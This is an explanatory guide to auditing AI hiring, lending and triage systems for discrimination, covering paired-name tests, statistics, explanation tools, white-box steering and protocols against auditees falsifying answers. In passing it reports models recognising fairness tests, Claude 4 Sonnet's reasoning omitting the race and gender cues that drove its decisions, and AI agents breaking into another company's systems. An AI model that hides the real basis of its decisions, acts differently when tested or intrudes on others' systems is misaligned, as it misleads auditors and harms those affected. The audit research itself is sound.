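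**The data may lack the trait that matters.** This failure is the hardest to notice because the results can look exactly like those for a fair program. Suppose a program rejects every disabled applicant, but disability is unrelated to anything in the auditor's data. Each cluster will then contain about the same share of disabled people and have about the same rejection rate. Before trusting a result that shows no disparity, an auditor should use a survey or official statistics to estimate how much that share varies between clusters. If it hardly varies, the search cannot detect discrimination against disabled applicants.

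## Testing with paired cases that differ in one personal trait

An auditor who has no record of applicants' race or disability can write the trait into made-up applications. In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected trait, such as a name, and checks whether the decisions differ. A consistent gap must come from the signal, not from differences in qualifications.

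Economists developed this method, called a *correspondence experiment*, to test human employers. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan report both gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for which they ran the same kind of experiment on language models.

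### Running the test and counting disagreements

Software can do in hours what takes months with human employers:

1. The auditor writes or collects applications that contain no sign of the applicant's identity.
2. The software makes two copies of each and adds a different cue to each copy, such as a typically Black or typically White name. It draws on many names per group, because any single name may have associations of its own.
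3. It submits each copy separately, with the same instructions, and records the decision.
4. It finds the pairs that got different decisions and counts how often each group came out ahead.

Gao and colleagues made four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

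The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, produced the same answer for both candidates in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the candidate with the White name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could easily produce such a split. It ignores the pairs that agree. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each group. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

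(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. The test treats the pairs as independent, although four pairs share each job posting. Gao and colleagues checked whether this mattered by resampling whole postings, and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Pairing also lets an auditor use much less data. With this rate of disagreement, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.12 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting that gap between two groups of unrelated applicants, an auditor would need about 8,700 people in each group if around half of them received callbacks.

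The net gap between groups can be small even when changing the trait changes many decisions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but its net gap was only 3.01 points in favour of Black names. That works out to about 2,180 pairs favouring the Black name and 1,460 favouring the White name. An auditor should publish both counts as well as the gap.

### Results for 14 language models

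GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. The table shows the five models for which Gao and colleagues discuss changes within a model family.

| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
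| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, seven clearly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The other two slightly favoured Black names, but the gap was not significant after correcting for the testing of 14 models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while of the 12 newer models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

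Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias first overshot and then improved. That fits the results, but they did not test it. They also had only one model from 2023, so they cannot show that other models of that time favoured White names. A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, so an auditor should use a two-sided test, which can detect a gap in either direction.

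### Separating the effect of a name from noise

Many language models give varying answers to the same question, so a different decision on one pair does not show that the name caused it. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly submitted identical hiring, loan and medical cases to language models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku returned the same score 35% of the time, while a Llama model with its randomness setting at zero did so 97% of the time.

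Differences in wording alone can also change decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewriting CVs without changing the candidates' competence reversed a large fraction of decisions, even with the models that were best at choosing the stronger candidate.

Random changes in decisions favour each group about equally often, so they don't create a gap in McNemar's test, though they make a real gap harder to detect. They are a bigger problem when an auditor uses the share of changed decisions to measure bias. If changing the name alters 6% of decisions and resubmitting the same CV alters 5%, most of that 6% is noise. Auditors should therefore include control pairs, such as exact copies and copies with two names from the same group.

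Comparing more than two groups can create a false alarm. If two scores for the same application differ by 4 points on average by chance, the highest and lowest of six such scores will differ by about 9 points on average. Morla and colleagues prove that the average spread of six scores is about 2.25 times the average difference between two if the noise follows a normal distribution. In an early draft of their paper, they compared a six-group spread with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. The correct baseline is the spread of six repeated scores for the same application.

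With that correction, they tested 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. Four, all in hiring, showed a consistent difference between groups. White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Auditors can also test this kind of software by planting a disparity. Morla and colleagues built a simulated screener that took 25 points off the score of anyone with a name from the list for Black women. Their software detected the gap, and it reported no gap for a simulated screener that ignored names. This check can catch programming errors, but a 25-point penalty is about ten times the gaps they found in real models, so an auditor should also plant gaps as small as the ones the audit is meant to detect.

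### How the prompt changes the result

Earlier research had suggested that telling a language model not to discriminate removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the same result with simple hiring prompts. They then kept the anti-discrimination instructions and added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

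Adding details about Meta brought the gaps back. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of interviewing Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

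The combined effect of these details would be hard to predict. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An audit with a simplified prompt can therefore pass a tool that discriminates in use. The auditor should test with the employer's actual prompt, settings and job information. Even Karvonen and Marks generally left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screener would have.

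The form of the question may also matter. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 made-up requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs. The models favoured members of minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked several requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 between applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the name, and $121 if they also told different stories, which made the test less obvious.

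Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. They did not find the reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had found.

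Follow-up tests ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in Lukk's study, but could not rule one out in lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran also let the models declare ties. They suggest that forcing models to rank applicants in a strict order may have caused part of the reversal in the earlier study.

The largest effect they measured came from the order of the list. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. The standardised effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first could mistake the order effect for racial bias. Rotating the order so that each group appears in each position equally often prevents this error.

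Showing a model applications side by side that are identical except for one trait can also produce a meaningless pass. In this study, the models ranked the applications as equal every time when only the applicants' race differed. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When the researchers asked the models what these comparisons were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. Mixing applications of different quality made the purpose much less obvious, and only 2% of answers then mentioned fairness or bias.

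Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false finding. A reworded prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants', but the two groups had been given different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared the same applications across both groups, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor who analyses only some of the pairs should check that both groups still have the same applications.

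### How the cue changes the result

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to signal a user's race or gender: a first name, an explicit statement such as "Black male", earlier conversations with a user from the group and, for race only, dialect. The study used 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for advice about health, salaries or the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

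For each model and type of advice, the researchers noted which group fared better on most of the cues. A test with a single cue gave a different direction from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, so an audit that uses only one cue could easily reach a conclusion that other cues would contradict. These percentages measure disagreement with the majority rather than error, because nobody knows the true direction and the majority could be wrong.

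Most of the disagreement about race came from dialect and earlier conversations. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, and never did for gender, which somewhat supports using names in audits. The study also covered advice to users, so its percentages may not apply to hiring or lending decisions.

A model may also fail to connect names with race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from prompts with typically Black names, it answered "Black" only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. Finding no gap with such names is therefore weak evidence that the model would ignore race if it were clearer. Before the main test, an auditor should check which group the model associates with each name.

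Stronger cues often change more than the trait being tested. Rewriting a request in African American English, for example, also changes its grammar and vocabulary. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that users were Black, yet it showed the largest gaps between dialect and standard English. Those gaps seem to be a response to the language itself, not to race. They could still harm Black users, but calling them a response to race would misstate the cause. An auditor should test several cues and report each result separately.

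### Other reasons why studies disagree

**Which sex a model favours can depend on the decision being tested.** Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In the callback study, by contrast, most of the newer models favoured women. According to Lukk, an earlier study found both patterns in the same two models, which preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries. An employer that uses a model both to choose candidates and to set salaries therefore needs to test it on each task.

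The salary result also depended on more than names, because the CVs used stereotypical descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same descriptions in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

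**Small studies can miss large gaps.** In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to treat made-up patients who differed in race and sex. Their first study found no significant difference after correction, but it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. None of the 1,386 comparisons in a larger second study was significant after correction.

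The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male reference patient got a high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model configuration and 93% from another. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next version, or even about the same model with different settings.

### Testing commercial screening software

Employers mostly buy their screening software, and its makers update it often. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one large supplier, Workday, must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, Gao and colleagues report. Writing new CVs by hand for every update would be slow, so some developers automate the writing too.

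*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write CVs with no sign of identity, then add one trait at a time, such as age, gender, disability or place of residence. The CVs include unqualified candidates, so the test can also detect a trait that wrongly moves someone up the ranking. The system ranks all versions against a job description, computes nine measures and marks each result as pass, investigate or fail.

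The demonstration used 100 base candidates, five jobs and ten versions of each candidate. Most results were within the limits, but a few measures of ranking stability and quality were borderline. One borderline result was for the neutral version, which had no added trait, so a borderline result does not always point to discrimination. The researchers tested a ranking model typical of commercial products, so the results do not show that any particular product is free of discrimination. A real product may also extract text from CVs, apply minimum requirements or filter by location, and each of these steps could introduce a gap between versions.

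The report applies a strict set of thresholds for research and a relaxed set for executives and lawyers. Yashwant and colleagues label the relaxed version clearly, but executives who see only that version could count a result as a pass even though it failed the strict thresholds. An auditor should show the results under both sets in the same table.

If a language model generates the CVs, it may change more than the intended trait. When it adds a disability, for example, it may also drop a qualification or make the writing less confident, and the test would then measure that change too. Software should compare the two versions line by line and reject any pair with unplanned differences. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using models from different families to write and rank the CVs, because a model may rank CVs written in its own style higher.

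Some tools test individual decisions while the software is in use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes one that runs alongside an employer's applicant tracking system, which stores and sorts applications. Testing a real application under two names could help explain a disputed rejection. The auditor should repeat each version several times, since a single changed result may be random.

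*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) advises giving made-up applicants phone numbers and web domains reserved for fictional or test use. Otherwise, a made-up CV could contain a real person's number.

### Using fewer queries

Vendors may charge for each query or limit how many an auditor can send. An adaptive test can reduce the number needed by using the answers so far to choose the next query. Avivi, Kline and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments*, calculated that adaptive testing could roughly halve the number of job applications needed to find a given number of discriminating employers. Most of the reduction comes from dropping jobs where the employer rarely calls anyone back or has already called back Black applicants.

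Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed an adaptive method for language models. It needs records with known correct answers and measures whether the model ranks people less accurately in one group than in another. The method works as follows:

1. The software queries the audited model on a small, balanced sample.
2. It trains two small models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
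3. It queries the audited model on the cases where the two small models disagree most.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

In a test on a deliberately biased comment filter, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. When the researchers accepted an error of 0.05, the saving was much smaller, with 148 queries needed instead of 212.

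The method did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries about the biographies, so it is a poor choice for audits with very few queries. In that test, its range of possible gaps also contained the true value less reliably, because the small models were very different from GPT-4.1-mini. The method also takes a lot of computing, which may cancel out the saving when queries are cheap.

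An auditor running ordinary paired tests can also save queries by stopping early, but needs to set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose there is no gap, and the auditor checks the results up to ten times, stopping the first time they are significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm then rises to about 19%. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for repeated checks, and an auditor who plans to use them should say so before the test starts.

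### What a paired test shows and misses

A well-run paired test measures the causal effect of a cue on the tested system's decisions. If the cue is a name, it may suggest social class or nationality as well as race. Morla and colleagues found that two models labeled people with Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings. A gap in decisions for those names could therefore result from presumed immigration status.

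A paired test can also miss discrimination through a *proxy*, a characteristic that is more common in one group, such as a postcode or a career gap. Suppose a program rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and selects half of the other applicants. If 30% of women and 5% of men have such a gap, the program selects 35% of women and 47.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. A test that changes only the name will not detect this disparity, because both copies of each CV have the same work history. Pymetrics scored applicants on games rather than CVs, so there was no name to change, but many positions still showed adverse impact.

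An auditor can test a suspected proxy by changing it directly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college alumni network. When the prompt included details about Meta, models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White ones. The researchers chose colleges with broadly similar academic standing, but a college can still suggest things about a candidate other than race.

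In the career gap example, paired CVs with and without a gap would show that a gap lowers the chance of selection by 50 percentage points. Women are 25 points more likely than men to have a gap, and 50% of 25 points is 12.5 points, the whole difference between their selection rates. The auditor can measure the 50-point effect with made-up CVs, but needs records of real applicants to learn how common gaps are among the men and women who apply.

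## Reading explanations and model internals

A paired test measures the effect of a detail the auditor chose to change. An explanation tool instead starts from a decision and estimates how much each input contributed to it, which group statistics cannot do. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* points out that an employer that fails a bias audit, or a candidate who contests a rejection, needs to know which factors were responsible. Auditors mainly hope to learn whether a protected attribute, or a proxy for one, drove a decision.

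### How the tools explain a refusal

Many tools calculate *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the things that produced it. The best-known software for this is SHAP.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 on income and late payments, and the bank refuses anyone below 50. The average score is 60, and one applicant gets 35. To see what her income does alone, the software keeps her income, fills in the late payments from other applicants' records, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose this gives 50. Keeping only her late payments gives 55. The software then adds the two inputs in each possible order:

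| Order | Effect of income | Effect of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 → 50 = −10 | 50 → 35 = −15 |
| Late payments first | 55 → 35 = −20 | 60 → 55 = −5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−15** | **−10** |

Income accounts for 15 of the 25 points by which she fell short of the average, and late payments for 10. The order in which the inputs are considered matters because this model deducts more points for a low income when the applicant has also paid late. Averaging over the possible orders splits that extra deduction equally between the two inputs. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually takes shortcuts, such as sampling some of them.

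A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the real model for applicants similar to a given applicant. The LIME tool makes many slightly altered versions of an application, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula might show that an extra €1,000 of income adds 2 points for similar applicants, but it could be quite wrong for someone who earns twice as much.

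A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) uses the example of a Mr Smith, who would have got his loan with €10,000 more income.

### Why a zero for race settles little

Suppose another lender's model adds up weighted inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) explains that, in such a model, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value for that input and the average. If race has no weight in the model, its Shapley value is zero for every applicant.

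But suppose the model also takes 20 points off anyone from a postcode area where 80% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live. Black applicants then lose an average of 16 points and White applicants 4, so the model produces a 12-point gap even though every explanation shows zero for race.

An auditor who has records of race can find this gap by averaging each input's Shapley values by group. If there are equal numbers of Black and White applicants, half of all applicants live in the area, so postcode's Shapley value is −10 for residents and +10 for everyone else. The average is −6 for Black applicants and +6 for White applicants, which accounts for the whole 12-point gap. The auditor still has to find out whether postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify its use.

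Some tools use another version of the calculation, which fills in the unknown inputs only from applicants who match on the known ones. Knowing only that an applicant is Black then lowers the expected score by 6 points, because most Black applicants live in the area. For a Black resident of the area, this version attributes −3 points to race and −7 to postcode, although the model never uses race. An auditor therefore has to know which version a tool uses before interpreting its figure for race.

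### Different tools, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-one had seen tools give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

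The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were closer to opposite than to identical for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 inputs. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

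Other comparisons found more overlap, but not enough to rely on a single tool. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), each tool listed six features to explain a transaction's score. LIME and SHAP shared 41% of these features, and LIME and a third tool shared 23.5%. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

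Some of this disagreement is harmless because the tools measure different things, as the two versions of the postcode calculation do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends investigating a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it, starting by checking whether both tools explain the same output and treat missing inputs the same way.

The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the pairs, SHAP ranked the inputs substantially differently for the two models. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models based on decision trees often disagreed with models that add up weighted inputs. Auditors who train a copy of a model they cannot query could therefore get the wrong explanation of its decisions, even if the copy matches every one.

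Explanations are also weak evidence about the world outside the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that SHAP and LIME do not reliably recover the direction or relative strength of real effects, even when the model is accurate. If SHAP shows that a postcode lowers a credit score, it does not follow that living there makes people less likely to repay.

### How many explanations an auditor would have to check

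A local surrogate describes the model only for applicants similar to the one whose decision it explains. To check the surrogate, an auditor needs the model's decisions on other people it covers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that the number of decisions needed can grow roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation covers. To find 100 people covered by an explanation, the auditor needs about 100,000 random applicants if it covers one in 1,000, and about 100 million if it covers one in a million.

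That share can shrink quickly as a model uses more inputs. In one of their examples, a straight-line explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 1/3^(*d*−1) of all cases, where *d* is the number of inputs. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 inputs and less than one in a billion with 20.

They built this example to be difficult, and real lending data may be easier. Their results also don't cover Shapley values, and they assume that the auditor sees only a random sample of decisions. An auditor who can submit made-up applications similar to a given applicant's may avoid part of the problem. Even a successful check would show only that the explanations match the model, which could still be biased.

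### Whether explanations help people notice bias

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 members of the public. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In the first round, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, and the model used women's colleges as a proxy for gender. Some also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

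The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender as an input, but not when it used the colleges. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's prediction, which made their decisions less fair. The researchers suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's advice.

Telling participants that the model was biased, and which colleges were linked to women, made those in the college groups more likely to recognise the unfairness. Their decisions became fairer only if they also had the charts. An auditor who reports that a model relies on an input should therefore also say which group it is linked to.

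Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the advice across groups, and adding the display made decisions only marginally fairer than the advice by itself. They also generated the displayed bias figures at random, so the study does not test whether people can correct a biased model.

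Explanations can also fail because people skip them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

### Relying less on the auditee's account

A language model's explanation of its decision may leave out a factor that influenced it. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet in a hiring test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 CVs, changing only the demographic signal reversed the decision. The reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

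An auditee can make the explanations it supplies look innocent. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the explanation tool, setting it up, and running it directly on the model. LIME and some versions of SHAP need only black-box access, though they send the model many queries for each explanation. The auditor can test the result by changing the input the tool identified as important and seeing whether the decision changes.

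Most of this is unnecessary for a simple model, because anyone can read a short decision tree or points formula and see exactly what it does with each input. The Dutch education agency's formula was this simple, but reading it would not have revealed its link to migration background. Complex models are often more accurate, so an auditee may have a legitimate reason to use one. The auditor can ask how much accuracy a simpler model would lose.

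### Finding race and gender inside a language model

With white-box access, an auditor can look for signs of race or gender in the model's calculations. As a language model processes a CV, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks averaged these separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". They did the same for gender.

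They then neutralised these signals. For example, if texts about White people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average −2, the software sets every CV to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the other activations unchanged. In four open models, this cut gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1.

The models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Neutralising a race direction derived from separate texts removed most of that advantage, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

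Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed gender from 1,000 loan profiles, shifted the model's activations step by step from masculine to feminine, and measured how its credit predictions changed. An ordinary paired test found a difference of less than 1 percentage point between men and women in Llama 3.1 8B's predicted chance of bad credit. The internal test found a difference of about 5 points, with less favorable predictions for men.

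In a follow-up, the researchers used first names that belong almost exclusively to one sex and found a gap of 4.3 points, which supported the larger figure. An auditor could have found this gap without examining the model's internals, but the first paired test had shown almost no gap, and the internal test gave a reason to keep looking.

The results for a legal model, Saul-7B, were much less stable. The model decided whether to convict defendants based on a short statement written in African American or mainstream White English. Convictions were about 3 points higher for the African American version, but the internal test gave a gap of about 20 points, or only 5 when it used a race direction from a different set of texts. Stating the defendant's race lowered convictions of Black defendants by 15 points. The size of the internal figure also depends on how far the software pushes the activations,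 so an auditor should not report it as the gap that real people face.

White-box access can also help trace where a bias came from. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, studied 29 language models making hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Models that had gone through *alignment*, later training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the ten models compared before and after alignment, this training greatly enlarged all three effects.

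In one of these models, Olmo 3 32B, the researchers tracked the change layer by layer. Alignment hardly affected the early layers, but by the last layer it had shifted decisions in favour of women and Black candidates and against disabled candidates. The model's alignment data are public, and the safety examples contained 40% less material supporting equality for disabled people than for racial groups. That may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this by retraining a model on more balanced data.

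### The arguments for and against white-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see a model's internals, documentation and training data, and that companies can allow this with minimal security risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box access lets auditors test the system that people actually face, works for any type of model, and raises fewer concerns about trade secrets, privacy and security.

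The value of white-box access depends on the audit question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small models to see what best improved an estimate of the demographic parity gap. More queries and more computing power generally helped much more than access to the models' internals, which makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs. In a separate test, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different query. An auditor who saw only the model's decisions did no better than guessing, and internal access helped most. These models had just five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

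The objections to white-box access have some merit. A company that hands over a model's parameters gives away a valuable product, and a leak would let others run the model. Black-box access also carries risks, since outsiders can use queries to copy some of a model's abilities or extract training data. White-box audits also need specialist staff and enough hardware to run the model, and the auditor has to find the race and gender directions again for each new model. An employer that rents a language model from a developer usually cannot offer access to its internals, so the auditor would have to ask the developer.

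Letting auditors work on the company's premises protects the model better, but the company can then set restrictive terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe an outside investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

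## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An auditor sees only the answers the system gave during the audit. Real applicants may get different ones, often for innocent reasons, such as a vendor updating its model the week after the audit or a recruiter changing the cut-off score. A company can also deliberately treat an auditor's queries differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

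### How few altered answers can hide a gap

Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and will fail the program if the selection rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. The true gap is 6 points. Each answer changes its group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by altering two answers. In general, the number of answers the company must alter is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If the smaller group had only 40 members, one altered answer would change its rate by 2.5 points.

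One safeguard is to include *check questions*, cases for which the auditor already knows how the system answers ordinary users, perhaps from sending them through the public website earlier. If the system gives a different answer during the audit, the auditor knows that something is wrong. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting falsification this way as

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *n* is the number of answers in the audit, *m* the number altered, *k* the number of check questions, and *q* the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. With 20 check questions that the company cannot recognise (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting two altered answers among 400, and about a 64% chance of detecting 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting two, the auditor would need to know the true answers to more than half of the 400 cases.

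Check questions also work best on a system that answers consistently. With a language model whose answers vary, one mismatch is weak evidence that the systems differ, so the auditor would have to ask each question several times in both settings.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will read

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that prevents the company from knowing which answers matter:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of cases, which should resemble the people the system really assesses.
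2. The company runs its system on the whole pool and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest does not reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the pool and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the check questions with their known answers.

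The third step uses *private information retrieval*. In a simplified version, the pool has four answers, which the company stores as 1, 0, 1, 1. To read the third, the auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends them. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results. The total is the third answer, 1, in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The encryption lets the company do this arithmetic without learning which answer the auditor read.

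Retrieving an answer takes little time and data. A 128-kilobyte database can hold about a million yes/no answers, and reading one entry took about a thousandth of a second and 8 kilobytes of data. With an 8-gigabyte database, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude the initial preparation. The company also has to run its system on every case in the pool, which could take far more computation than retrieval if the system is a large language model.

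Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit by calculating how many answers a company would alter to hide half of its gap. Their calculation used a pool twice the size of the audit and gave the company a 20% chance of recognising each check question.

| Data and groups compared | Answers altered: ordinary audit | Answers altered: hidden audit | Detected with 50 check questions: ordinary | Detected with 50 check questions: hidden |
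|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The real gains are probably smaller. Detection depends on the share of answers altered, and a larger pool raises that share only because the company, not knowing which cases the auditor will read, alters extra answers as a safety margin. The researchers assume a very cautious margin, with the company removing the whole gap instead of half. By the usual normal approximation, altering about 95 answers in the COMPAS test would give the company an 80% chance of passing. The auditor would then detect the falsification about 75% of the time, rather than 90%.

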